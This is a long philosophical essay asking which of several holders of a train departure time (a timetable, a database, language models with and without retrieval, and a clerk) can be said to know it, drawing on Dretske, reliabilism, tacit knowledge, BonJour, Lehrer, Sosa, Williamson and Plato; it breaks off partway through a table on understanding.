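Beliefs can be false, whereas information cannot, so a belief must be more than a state that carries information. Dretske explained false belief by proposing that a state's content is the information it was developed to carry. Blue on a map means water because mapmakers use it for that purpose, and it still means water where the mapmaker was wrong and there is none. Brain states get their roles through learning. A child learning what birds are sees examples and is corrected until something in her head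 responds consistently to birds. If she then points at an aeroplane and says "bird", that state has occurred without the information it was developed to carry, and she has a false belief. Egan's *How to think about mental content* quotes a later remark of Dretske's that only a system able to get things wrong has "something approximating meaning" when it gets them right.

In *Naturalizing Semantics*, Slater argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible in the way he hoped. The difficulty is explaining why the child who calls an aeroplane a bird is making a mistake, and why the child's state didn't mean "bird or aeroplane" all along. Dretske needs a point at which learning is over and the content is settled, and it is hard to find one in a child's life. It is easier to find one for a language model, because training has a definite end.

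In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske himself denied that the computers of his day had this kind of meaningful internal state. He explained in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986) that symbols must have some relevance to the thing that manipulates them. The time in the railway's database matters to passengers and staff, who give it its meaning, as mapmakers do for the blue patch.

It is less clear what Dretske should say about language models, because no programmer assigns meanings to their weights. The weights acquire their role during training, a little like the states in a child's head. Dretske discussed a child who is learning to recognise water. Every sample she sees also contains oxygen, but she has not learned to recognise oxygen, as her teachers could find out by showing her rust, which contains oxygen too. Likewise, if every newspaper had misprinted the train's time as 22:50,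 training would have made "22:50" the model's likely answer. This suggests that the model learned to track what people write about trains, and tracks trains only as far as the writers do. The clerk would also have believed the misprint if she had only the newspapers, but she can check the time by watching the train leave.

### Judging the process instead of the signal

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979), avoids Dretske's demand for certainty. Seeing things in good light counts as a reliable process, unlike wishful thinking. A process does not have to be perfect to be reliable, so an instrument or a memory can fail occasionally and still qualify. For processes that start from other beliefs, such as inference, Goldman asked only that they usually produce true beliefs when the starting beliefs are true. Copying a time from a retrieved page resembles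 these processes. It may be very reliable when the page is correct, but even careful copying from an outdated page can give the wrong time.

The two theories can disagree about particular people. Dretske describes a man so gullible that he believes almost anything people tell him, even that there are three elephants in the garden. One day he looks out and sees three elephants there. Dretske says that he now knows they are there, because this time the information caused his belief. A reliabilist will agree if the process being assessed is seeing large animals in daylight, but may disagree if it is forming beliefs about elephants in the garden, since the man's record on those may be terrible.

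Every belief results from a process that one can describe broadly or narrowly, and the theory does not by itself settle which description to use. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Take an imaginary language model that is good at capital cities and bad at citations. It answers 1,000 questions, of which 900 ask for capitals and 100 ask for the source of some finding:

| Process to be assessed | Correct answers | Reliability |
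|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about capitals | 891 of 900 | 0.99 |
| Supplying citations | 30 of 100 | 0.30 |
| Answering factual questions | 921 of 1,000 | 0.92 |

When the model supplies a correct citation, the process that produced it is reliable on the broadest description and unreliable on the narrower one. Always choosing the narrowest description does not help, because a process described so narrowly that it has occurred only once is perfectly reliable if the answer was right and completely unreliable if it was wrong. Every true belief would then count as justified. Time causes a similar problem. The model without retrieval may have answered questions about the last train correctly for years and then begun to answer them wrongly, although nothing inside it had changed.

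A common reply is that we should assess whichever process actually operates in the thinker, at the level of detail that psychology uses to explain behaviour. For a language model, the question is then partly about its internal workings. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer can more simply look at how the model has done on questions of the same sort. For the citation, that means using the figure of 0.30, however good the model is at capitals.

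However, a good record does not make the system itself a knower. Beisbart gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of the predictions are very accurate, and he thinks we are justified in believing the next one, but this is a claim about our beliefs. Reliabilism is a theory of what makes a belief justified, so it implies that a machine can have knowledge only if it has beliefs. Critics of reliabilism doubt that reliability is enough even for people, citing cases like Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant and Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp, who have reliable sources they know nothing about.

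### Information that guides action

L. A. Paul's *Knowledge in Animals and Machines*, published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in January 2026, starts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's more permissive definition of knowing as possessing information and using it to guide action. This definition can apply to very simple creatures, and Paul's classification works upwards from *C. elegans*, a roundworm with about 300 neurons. She also describes "instrumental" forms of belief and knowledge. In an earlier article with Ilker Yildirim, she used "instrumental knowledge" for what a language model gains through next-word generation, in contrast to the worldly knowledge that people have.

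One worry is that this definition counts too many systems as knowing. If the railway connects its database to the screen on the platform, the stored time determines what the screen shows, and so in some sense guides what the system does. Piccinini and Hetherington defend a related view with more conditions, on which knowing a fact means knowing how to represent it, how to ground the representation in the fact itself, and how to use the representation to guide action when needed. The last condition helps distinguish the clerk from the database. The clerk can use the time of the train to suggest a taxi, tell a friend to hurry dinner, or decide when to lock the waiting room, while the database uses it only for the one purpose a programmer chose. There is probably no sharp boundary for how many uses are enough.

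Language models do better than the database on this measure. Given a page that shows 22:10, a model may work out that someone arriving at 22:20 has missed the train, and if it is connected to a booking service, it may order her a taxi. Paul's contrast between machines and other knowers relies on the premise that language models lack world models, meaning internal representations of how things are arranged that a system can use to work out what would happen. This premise looks too strong as a claim about every language model, since Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2023 finding such a representation in a network trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. But representing a game board is much simpler than representing a town with trains and taxis. A safer premise would be that language models have world models for some subjects and not for others. On that premise, finding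 out whether a model can use a fact about a train in more than one way requires testing it on trains.

### Looking inside the model

The gullible man and the imaginary citation model both raise the question of what happens inside a system when it gives a right answer. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, addresses this question using a theory that Martin Davies published in 1990. Davies distinguished three things that people might mean by saying that a system knows a rule. The system may have explicit knowledge, storing a statement of the rule and retrieving it to produce its output. It may merely behave in a way that conforms to the rule. Or it may have tacit knowledge, an intermediate case in which the system stores no readable statement, but something in its internal structure corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour.

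Conformity is a weak notion because the same behaviour can fit many rules. A network that distinguishes cats from dogs may conform to a rule about ears and equally to a rule about pupils. To explain what more is needed, Budding imagines a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

1. **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs can be described as being about something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower meet this condition easily.
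2. **Causal systematicity.** One internal mechanism, which Davies called a causal common factor, is involved in all the answers that turn on the same fact. Every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is goes through it, however the sentence is worded.
3. **Syntactic structure.** The inputs about that fact share some physical property that leads them to the common mechanism.

A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail the second condition, although its answers might be just as good. An experimenter can tell the two networks apart by altering them, because a change to the common mechanism affects every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while a change to one memorised sentence affects only one answer.

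Davies thought that neural networks failed the third condition because the same word produces different patterns of activity in different contexts. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee", so there may be nothing that all the inputs share. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models convert words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs down similar paths, even if no two are exactly alike.

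Budding's evidence for the second condition comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a language model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored one part at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. This pointed to certain components in the middle layers. They then changed the weights there to replace one fact with another, for example so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model usually gave the new location even when the question was reworded, and its answers to unrelated questions mostly stayed the same. In another of Budding's examples, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin mentions passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

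This looks much more like a shared mechanism than a list of memorised sentences, but Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings, and some changed unrelated answers. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the tracing method finds where a fact is held. Budding also relies on GPT-J, an early model. She thinks it reasonable to assume that later and better models also have tacit knowledge, though better performance alone would not show it, because memorising more sentences improves performance too.

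Even if Budding is right about the mechanism, it does not follow that a model knows where the Eiffel Tower is, because the edited model has the same kind of mechanism for a falsehood. Davies's conditions require neither truth nor a good source. They fit the belief half of Dretske's definition better than the whole, since a state that a system uses to answer many different questions functions at least partly as a belief. Budding deliberately leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense, and she acknowledges in Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?* that it is a limited form.

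The experiments may be more useful to reliabilists, who would have some reason to assess a model's answers about two subjects together if the same mechanism produces them, and separately if different mechanisms do. This would make the choice of process less arbitrary, although a mechanism can itself be described more or less broadly.

### Which of the five knows the time?

The printed timetable is the first candidate ruled out as a knower. It carried information about the train before the change, but it had no beliefs and did nothing with the time. After the change, it no longer carries that information.

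The database carries the information that the last train leaves at 22:10, if we can assume that employees enter changes promptly and correctly. In Davies's terms it even has explicit knowledge, which the language model lacks. Dretske would still deny that it knows, because its entries mean something only to the people who use them. Someone who thinks that guiding action is enough for knowledge could say that the database knows the time once the railway connects it to the screen, but would then have trouble denying that a thermostat has knowledge.

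The model without retrieval now gives a false answer, so the only open question is whether it knew the time before the change. Perhaps the training texts mentioned this train often enough for the model to give the right time reliably. But if it would also have given a plausible evening time for a station it had hardly any data about, its correct answer was close to a guess. We would need its record on small stations to decide, and its record on capital cities would not help.

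The model with retrieval has the strongest claim to knowledge of the three machines. If its answer changes whenever the time on the page changes, and the collection reliably supplies the current page, then the answer depends on the train's actual time in roughly the way Dretske required. The model can also use the time for more than one purpose, at least while the page is in its input. The remaining doubt is whether the model has a belief. Anyone who counts a temporary state that guides answers and inferences as a belief should accept that the system knows when the last train leaves, though those who follow Dretske in requiring that the symbols matter to the system itself will probably disagree.

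The clerk knows on all of these accounts. The notice carried the information, reading it is a reliable process, and she uses that information to help travellers. None of the accounts requires her to have an opinion about how reliable the notice is.

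## The view that knowing requires awareness of one's grounds and limits

Other philosophers think the clerk does need some idea of how far to trust the notice. In their view, someone who gives right answers with no idea where they come from or what they don't cover does not know the things she gets right.

### Socrates and the craftsmen

In Plato's *Apology* (21–23), Socrates tells the jury at his trial in Athens how he got his reputation. A friend had asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess answered that no one was. Puzzled, Socrates went to question a politician many people thought wise. In the translation hosted by Perseids, an online collection of classical texts, he decides that neither of them knows anything "fine and good". But the politician thinks he knows something when he does not, while Socrates does not think he knows what he doesn't,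 and this makes Socrates wiser in one small respect. Later in the speech (29, in a Perseids text first printed in 1914), he describes the fear of death as the same mistake, because nobody knows that death is bad, yet people fear it as though they knew it was the greatest of evils.

The popular saying "I know that I know nothing" does not appear in that form in Plato, and Socrates does claim to know a few things, such as that it is bad to do wrong.

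After the politician, Socrates questioned the poets and the craftsmen. The poets had written fine things but explained them worse than almost any bystander could. The craftsmen knew much that Socrates did not, but they thought their skill made them wise about the most important matters too. Socrates still says that they knew their crafts, even though they were wrong about where their knowledge ended. So the *Apology* treats recognising one's limits as part of wisdom, but gives little support to the stronger claim that nobody can know anything without it.

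### Four things that come apart

People who say that a knower must be "aware" of her own knowledge may have any of several things in mind:

- Knowing that one knows. The clerk knows that the last train leaves at 22:10, and she also knows that she is not just guessing.
- Knowing what one does not know. If a traveller asks about ferries, she tells him that she has no idea.
- Accepting that one may be wrong. She realises that even an official notice could contain a misprint.
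- Being able to say why one believes something. She can point to the notice.

Having one of these does not guarantee the others. A year from now the clerk may have forgotten how she learned the new time and be unable to say why she believes it, but most people would say she still knows it. A pedant may be able to cite a source for everything he believes without ever admitting that a source could be wrong. If Radford was right about Albert, the quiz contestant who thought his correct date was a guess, Albert knew when Queen Elizabeth died without knowing that he knew.

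Fallibilism is the view that one can know something on grounds that do not rule out every possibility of error. On this view, the clerk can know that she knows the time and also accept that she may be wrong about it, though the two may seem to conflict. The notice would have looked just as official if a printer had typed 22:10 instead of 22:16, so her grounds are compatible with the train's leaving at another time. A fallibilist can say that she knows the time anyway if there is no misprint, but if there is one, she does not know it, however careful she was.

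In the 1990s, David Lewis pressed an awkward consequence of fallibilism. It sounds close to a contradiction to say "She knows when the train leaves, but she can't rule out that it leaves at some other time". But requiring people to rule out every conceivable mistake is worse, at least for anyone who thinks people know train times, because hardly any evidence about a timetable can do that. Even Dretske, who required a probability of 1 for knowledge, reached it only by holding the background conditions fixed.

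Being fallible is also different from recognising it. All five holders of the departure time are fallible, and the clerk could know the time without having heard of fallibilism or thought about misprints. Giving a warning about possible errors is not enough to show this recognition. Many timetables carry the warning "times subject to alteration", and a language model may end its answers with a notice that it can make mistakes. A warning that accompanies every answer, right or wrong, doesn't help the reader tell which ones to doubt.

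### Norman and Mr Truetemp

The modern case for requiring awareness rests largely on two thought experiments. Laurence BonJour introduced the first in 1980. It describes Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence about that either.

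BonJour thought it irrational and irresponsible of Norman to hold this belief. He argued that a person has a duty to reflect critically on what she believes, and that anyone who did so would give up a belief if, as far as she could tell, she had no reliable way of getting it right. Smithies, in *Reflection On*, sets out the argument in two premises: a belief is justified only if the person holds it on the basis of reflection, and Norman does not hold his belief on that basis. According to BonJour, it makes no difference whether Norman thinks he is clairvoyant if he has no justification for thinking so.

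In a 1990 example by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of it. He has no idea that the device is there. He is slightly puzzled to be thinking about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks them against a thermometer. He now thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer says that Truetemp surely does not know this, because he has no idea why the thought came to him or that such thoughts are nearly always correct.

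A reliabilist seems to have to say that both men know. In a later version of his case, BonJour added that, as far as the clairvoyant can tell, her beliefs have the same status as a stray hunch. Similarly, even if the language model reliably gave the right time for this station before the railway changed the train, it may have had no internal sign that this answer was more reliable than a time it made up for another station.

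Reliabilists have several replies. Zalabardo (2006), in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, suspects that the example distorts our judgement. BonJour chose clairvoyance because nobody assumes that a clairvoyant knows her method is reliable. We readily say that someone on a platform who sees a train approaching knows it is coming, but we may be assuming that she knows her eyes are reliable, so her case does not show that reliability alone is enough. But many of us are convinced that clairvoyance does not exist, and may stay convinced even when told to suppose that it does. We may be calling Norman's belief unjustified because we cannot quite imagine that his method works.

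This is a fair worry about Norman, but it does not carry over easily to Truetemp, since a thermometer is not mysterious. Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, has a reply that covers both cases. She points out that in Lehrer's description the device first makes Truetemp think of a temperature, and he then accepts the thought. Thinking of something is not yet believing it. When an odd thought strikes people, they normally stop and ask where it came from, and this deliberate checking is only as good as the material they have to check it against. Truetemp has none and accepts the thought anyway. Nagel concludes that his way of forming beliefs, taken as a whole, is unreliable even though it has produced a string of truths, so a reliabilist can agree that he does not know.

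Lehrer could answer that the device also causes the acceptance, and only for temperatures, so the two stages together never go wrong. I find it hard to see how a reliabilist could then call the process unreliable without describing it more broadly, which brings back the problem of choosing the right description. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several other reliabilist replies fail, and appeals instead to higher-order defeat, which occurs when a person has reason to doubt how she formed a belief, whether or not she has reason to think it false. A clerk who hears that a prankster has been putting up notices is in this position. If Norman and Truetemp are too, then a reason for doubt that they ignore undermines their beliefs, and people with no such reason might know things without any view of their own reliability.

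### Do other people agree about Truetemp?

When Lehrer says "surely not", he assumes that readers will share his verdict. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) tested how stable that verdict is. They gave students a version in which a falling rock rewires the brain of a man called Charles so that he is always right about the temperature. Students rated how strongly they agreed that Charles knows it is 71 degrees in his room, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 2.8 when this was the first case they read. It was 2.4 after a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor has read that two cleaning products make a poisonous gas. It was 3.2 after a clear case of ignorance, in which a man has a "special feeling" about a coin toss and happens to be right. They concluded that a verdict this unstable is poor evidence against reliabilism.

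The shift has not replicated well. When later experimenters put the same case to 1,626 people, the average rating was about 3.6 when the case was read on its own and about 3.5 when it followed either of the other cases. A version with yes-or-no answers did produce a shift. Of the people who read only Charles's case, 39% said that he knows, compared with 57% of those who read it after the coin toss case. But a version close to Lehrer's own wording produced no reliable difference.

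This makes the verdicts look more stable than Swain and her colleagues thought, but it does not help Lehrer much. In the version closest to his wording, 61% of the people who read the case on its own said that Charles *does* know. Some of them may have meant only that he has the right answer. Still, an argument that starts from the claim that Truetemp obviously does not know is weaker if most readers do not find this obvious.

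### Sosa's two grades of knowledge

Ernest Sosa has suggested that Truetemp's defenders and critics may be talking about different grades of knowledge. Carter and McKenna, in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*, explain his view with the example of an archer. Her shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows her skill, and apt if it hits the target *because* of her skill. A shot that hits only because one gust of wind blew it off course and another blew it back is not apt. Beliefs aim at truth as shots aim at targets, so a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge.

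In Sosa's early version, reflective knowledge also requires a person to understand how her belief came about and how it fits with her other beliefs. In his later work, a second competence has to guide the one that produces the belief. A good archer can shoot well and can also judge which shots are worth taking. Similarly, someone with the best sort of reflective knowledge can judge when her eyesight or her sources are good enough to rely on, and that judgement guides her in forming the belief. Carter and McKenna explain guidance roughly as sensitivity to reasons for doubt. If she has reason to worry about her eyesight, she also worries about what she thinks she saw.

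Suppose a traveller happens to read the only current timetable in a hall of outdated ones. Under the compromise, she has what Sosa calls animal knowledge of the departure time, because she read a correct sheet competently, but she lacks reflective knowledge. Hilary Kornblith, a persistent critic of Sosa, objects that this treatment is uneven. If the outdated timetables nearby do not undermine her reading, he argues, they should not undermine her judgement that conditions are good for reading. Carter and McKenna reply that the two competences are different. A basketball player can shoot well indoors even if he might easily have been playing in a gale outside, and he does not need to be able to tell the difference. But judging whether conditions are suitable means telling good conditions from bad, which the traveller could not have done.

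Kornblith also doubts that the distinction is worth drawing. One could distinguish knowledge gained on weekdays from knowledge gained at weekends, but that would be no reason to build a theory on the difference. *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* defends the second level because a theory with only one level leaves some problems unsolved, and describes it roughly as knowing that one knows. Carter and McKenna think that it has to be more than this, since philosophers already have a name for knowing that one knows. The idea of guidance seems to me the best answer to Kornblith, because guidance affects what people do. A clerk who learns that someone has been forging notices will stop giving out 22:10 if she has the second competence, but will carry on if she lacks it.

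Smithies agrees that there are two grades but thinks Sosa sets the standard for the lower one too low. If the right kind of reliability is enough for animal knowledge, then a clairvoyant child has it, but Smithies thinks there is no sense in which such a child knows where the President is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* mentions a position that would soften the disagreement, on which knowledge does not require justification but justification still matters.

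### Infants, plovers and endless checking

A common objection to BonJour is that his requirement is far too demanding. People form most of their beliefs without reflecting on them, so by his standard they know very little. Infants and animals would know nothing. Kornblith points to piping plovers, which pretend to have a broken wing to lure predators away from the nest, and to chimpanzees that fish for termites with sticks. He also cites three-year-olds who talk fluently but fail the false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone else can be wrong about where an object is. He argues that in these cases the animal or child combines information and responds to reasons without thinking of them *as* reasons.

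Requiring only the ability to reflect does not help much, because Norman presumably has this ability and neglects to use it, whereas a plover probably lacks it. Sosa can say that plovers have animal knowledge. Smithies instead builds on William Alston's suggestion that a justified belief is one that *could* survive critical reflection. Even if the plover cannot reflect, we can ask whether its belief would survive if an idealised counterpart with the same evidence reflected on it. The plover's belief that a fox is near the nest would presumably survive, since the bird can see the fox. Norman's belief would not, because he has no evidence for it.

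This handles the examples well, but the test now concerns the evidence on which a belief rests and no longer requires the knower to be aware of anything about herself. A philosopher who accepts it cannot say that a machine fails to know simply because it is unable to reflect.

Another objection is that the requirement to reflect never ends. If the clerk's belief about the train is justified only when she has reflected that the notice is trustworthy, she must also reflect on whether she is a good judge of notices, then on whether *that* reflection was sound, and so on. Kornblith observes that wherever she stops, her justification depends on something she has not examined. Zalabardo describes a related problem about evidence. If every justified belief needs support from other justified beliefs, the support must go on forever, run in a circle or stop at a belief that has none.

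BonJour once defended a version of the circle, on which beliefs justify one another by fitting together. He later gave this up and argued that some beliefs rest on a reason that is available to the believer but is not itself a belief in need of support. The regress is a serious problem for anyone who demands that every belief be examined before it counts as knowledge, but it is much less of a problem for Sosa. On his view, the understanding that raises animal knowledge to reflective knowledge can itself be mere animal knowledge, so one extra level is enough. The clerk needs to be a competent judge of notices, but she does not need to have checked that she is one.

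### Is reflection any better than what it checks?

Kornblith's most general complaint is that philosophers expect too much of reflection. A review of his book *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as calling reflection on one's beliefs "a mixed bag" that sometimes improves them, sometimes worsens them and sometimes leaves them unchanged. When people ask themselves why they believe something, he says, they often make up reasons without noticing, and then believe those reasons produced the belief. A clerk who settled on 22:10 because of a dream might sincerely tell a traveller that she had read it on the notice.

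A fallible check can still be useful, however. Imagine a clerk who answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly, and who withdraws an answer whenever it seems doubtful on reflection:

| | Correct answers left | Wrong answers left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| She withdraws 60% of her wrong answers and 5% of her correct ones | 855 | 40 | about 96% |
| She withdraws 20% of both | 720 | 80 | 90% |

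In the middle row, she misses 40 mistakes and discards 45 good answers when she reflects, but her remaining answers are still better than before. In the last row, reflection only reduces the number of answers, and if it also made her surer of the rest, she would be worse off. The value of reflection depends on whether it picks out the mistakes, which is an empirical question. Nagel cites psychological research suggesting that cautious, systematic thinking makes people more reliable, other things being equal, although haste, distraction or a wish to reach a particular conclusion can spoil it. People may also do better when somebody else questions them than when they question themselves. Kornblith seems right that reflection has no special authority, but it may still be worth having.

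### Williamson's tree

The KK principle holds that whoever knows something knows, or is at least in a position to know, that she knows it. This is stronger than the view that we know many things about our surroundings and also know that we know them, which Longworth (2018) calls natural to think in *Kern on Knowledge and Fallible Capacity*. Timothy Williamson's objection to the KK principle, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), would apply even to people who reflect perfectly.

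Williamson imagines a man called Mr Magoo looking at a distant tree. The tree is 666 inches tall. Magoo can see that it is not tiny, but he cannot judge its height to the nearest inch. Suppose also that he has thought the matter through, so that he knows everything about it that he is in a position to know. The argument then runs:

1. If the tree is n + 1 inches tall, Magoo does not know that it is not n inches tall, because he cannot see the difference. This is the margin for error, and Magoo knows that it applies to him.
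2. Assume the KK principle, so that whenever Magoo knows something of this kind, he knows that he knows it.
3. Magoo also knows whatever he correctly deduces from things he knows.
4. He knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
5. By step 2, he knows that he knows this. But by step 1 he would *not* know it if the tree were 1 inch tall. So he deduces, and by step 3 knows, that the tree is not 1 inch tall.
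6. The same reasoning takes him from 1 inch to 2, from 2 to 3, and eventually to the conclusion that he knows the tree is not 666 inches tall.

The tree is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know something false, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. Williamson rejects the KK principle, which seems to me more plausible than rejecting step 3, although philosophers still defend the principle. The case against step 3 is that a tiny risk of error in each deduction could add up over 666 of them. But it is then hard to say which deduction fails, since each looks good on its own.

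The argument counts against one item on the earlier list, the requirement that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. It does not show that people can know things without recognising their limits, because it depends on Magoo knowing exactly how poor his eyesight is. The clerk may still know that she often knows, and know fairly well when she does not.

### What "awareness" has to mean

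"Awareness" can refer to conscious experience, or simply to having information about one's own state available for use. Ned Block drew a similar distinction in 1995. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. It is access conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for guiding action and speech. One of Block's examples is someone deep in conversation who suddenly notices that a drill has been running outside for some time. In Block's description, she was hearing the drill all along, but the information was not available to her until she noticed it.

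Block also imagined the reverse, a blind person with "superblindsight". Real blindsight patients can often guess correctly what is in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. Block's imaginary patient has learned to prompt himself, so that the information comes to mind without any visual experience. He resembles Truetemp, but adding an experience would not give Truetemp what he lacks. If the surgeon adjusted the device so that each reading came with a faint tingle, Truetemp would be no better placed to trust the reading. If the surgeon instead sent him a letter explaining the device and its record, most people would agree that he could know the temperature from then on. Lehrer's case therefore depends on whether Truetemp has information about the source available to him, not on what it feels like to have it.

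The same is true of Sosa's guidance, which requires a person to take account of reasons for doubt, and of the Socratic ability to stop where one's knowledge stops. Nagel describes an even less demanding ability. When people recall what they had for breakfast, they automatically use the vividness and ease of the memory as signs of where it came from, and they are generally more confident when they are more reliable. They usually could not say how they do this, so they are using information about their own state that they cannot report.

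BonJour later stopped the regress differently, with reasons that are features of conscious experience. If justification must end there, a system with no experience could not have justified beliefs of this sort, however well it monitored itself. But this conclusion depends on his theory of where justification ends, and the Norman and Truetemp cases do not support that theory over its rivals. Experience may not be a secure stopping place either. Williamson used a margin-for-error argument to show that someone who warms up very gradually through a morning can at some point still feel cold without being in a position to know that she does.

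Most of the case for requiring awareness leaves open whether a machine without experiences could meet the requirement. The machine would need a state that varies with how likely its answer is to be right and that affects what it does next.

### The five holders again

The printed timetable plainly fails this requirement. Even if it carries a warning that times may change, the warning was as prominent when 22:40 was correct as it is now that the time is wrong.

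The database can come a little closer to awareness of its grounds and limits. It may store the date of each update beside the departure time, and a query about a train with no entry will return an empty result. A programmer could also make it withhold any time that nobody had confirmed for a year. Information about the database's own records would then affect its output. But the rule catches only one sort of fault that a programmer foresaw, and it would miss an incorrect time entered yesterday. A defender of the view can also argue that checking one's beliefs requires having beliefs, and that the database has none.

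The language model without retrieval now gives the wrong time, but it could still recognise its limits to some degree. For example, it could warn that its information may be out of date, and do so more often for timetables than for the dates of battles. Before the change, its answer was right, but it was in Norman's position unless something in it marked the answer as better founded than a guess. Only experiments on the model can settle whether anything did.

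With retrieval, the model can cite a page as the reason for its answer, but the citation could be as detached from the answer's real cause as the reasons people make up to explain themselves. One test is to change only the date at the top of the page, so that the timetable appears to have expired two years ago. If the model then warns the traveller or searches again, its answer depends on how good its source is as well as on what the source contains. Anyone who grants that the model has beliefs could then credit it with something like Sosa's reflective knowledge. If it gives 22:10 exactly as before, it has animal knowledge at most, and BonJour would say that it has no knowledge at all.

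The clerk normally passes this test. She knows that the time came from an official notice, would doubt it if the notice were handwritten, and sends people elsewhere when they ask about ferries. But a clerk who believed every sheet of paper on the noticeboard would fail, as the model does, and on BonJour's view she would not know when the last train leaves either.

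## The view that knowing requires understanding

A clerk may be good at judging which notices are reliable and still have no idea why the railway moved the last train. Some philosophers would call this a gap in her knowledge of the train. Others would say that she has knowledge but lacks understanding, which they consider better.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (97–98, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates compares a guide who knows the way to the town of Larissa with one who has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Socrates says that the second will be just as good a guide as long as his opinion is correct, and Meno wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more highly than correct opinion.

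Socrates answers with an old legend that the sculptor Daedalus made statues that could move. A loose statue is worth little because it runs away, but it is worth a great deal once tied down. True opinions also escape until a person ties them down with "causal reasoning", in Lamb's translation. The version in Haslanger's philosophy course handout, *Text Analysis Presentation*, has "an account of the reason why" instead. Once tied down, the opinions become knowledge and stay in place.

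Suppose the notice at the station explains that engineers now close the line at 23:00 every night. The journey to the terminus takes 45 minutes. A train that left at 22:40 would arrive at 23:25, after the closure, while one that leaves at 22:10 arrives at 22:55. A clerk who has worked this out understands why the train now leaves at 22:10. If a colleague insists that it still leaves at 22:40, she can explain why it can't. A clerk who remembers only the departure time may give up her opinion as soon as someone contradicts her.

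The reasoning must offer more than stability, since the ink on the old timetable is more stable than any belief. It also connects the departure time to the closure. If the engineers finish their work in the spring, the first clerk will suspect that 22:10 is about to go out of date, but the second will have no reason to.

The strong claim is that nobody knows a fact without understanding why it is so. It is easily confused with a weaker claim, that a person can know a fact without understanding it, but that understanding is a separate and greater achievement. Plato seems to make the strong claim, though this depends on how one translates *episteme*, the Greek word usually translated as "knowledge". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars, including Myles Burnyeat and Julia Annas, have argued that "understanding" is often closer, because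 Plato had in mind a systematic grasp of a subject. If they are right, Socrates was describing how true opinion becomes understanding. Either way, his own example fits the strong claim badly, because the guide who knows the road seems to know it from having walked it, and it is hard to say what cause he has reasoned out.

### Grasping a whole subject

Modern philosophers mostly defend the weaker claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* observes that a student who memorises many facts from a textbook may know a lot but understand very little. It is harder to imagine someone understanding a lot while knowing hardly anything.

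Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and other connections among pieces of information about it. All of a person's central beliefs about the subject must be true, but minor mistakes reduce understanding without ruling it out. A clerk can understand the evening service while being wrong about how many coaches the 19:05 has, but presumably not if she thinks the line stays open all night. Kvanvig's view still needs an account of what makes a belief central.

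Catherine Elgin also thinks that what we understand is a fairly comprehensive and coherent body of information, but she allows even central beliefs in it to be false. A seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes has some grasp of evolution, although humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Copernicus was wrong to think that the Earth's orbit around the sun is a circle, but he understood the planets better than Ptolemy had.

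Duncan Pritchard replies that scientists often use a theory without believing it. A chemist who works with the ideal gas law knows that no real gas obeys it exactly, so she need not have any false beliefs. But Copernicus believed in circular orbits, so this reply does not apply to him. Kvanvig could say that Copernicus's understanding rested on the true but less specific belief that the Earth moves round the sun. Elgin anticipates this reply and points out that present-day astronomers would not accept even that claim without qualification.

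Kvanvig separates understanding from knowledge in another way. He imagines a reader whose history book gets everything wrong about the Comanche, and whose dyslexia happens to correct every error. This reader knows nothing about the subject, since she is right by accident, but Kvanvig thinks she could understand it because she sees how the facts fit together. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, and several others find it implausible that anyone could come to understand the world by such luck. The disagreement matters for language models because their training texts contain many errors. If Kvanvig is right, a model with an accurate grasp of a subject could understand it even if its sources were too unreliable to give it knowledge.

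### What someone who understands can do

Kvanvig uses "grasping" as a metaphor and doesn't explain it. In her account of understanding *why* something is so, Alison Hills replaces the metaphor with a list of six abilities, which the table applies to the clerk. The fact to be explained is that the last train can no longer leave at 22:40. The reason is that the line closes at 23:00 and the journey takes 45 minutes.

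| Ability | What the clerk does |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of the fact | She reads the notice and sees why 22:40 is too late. |
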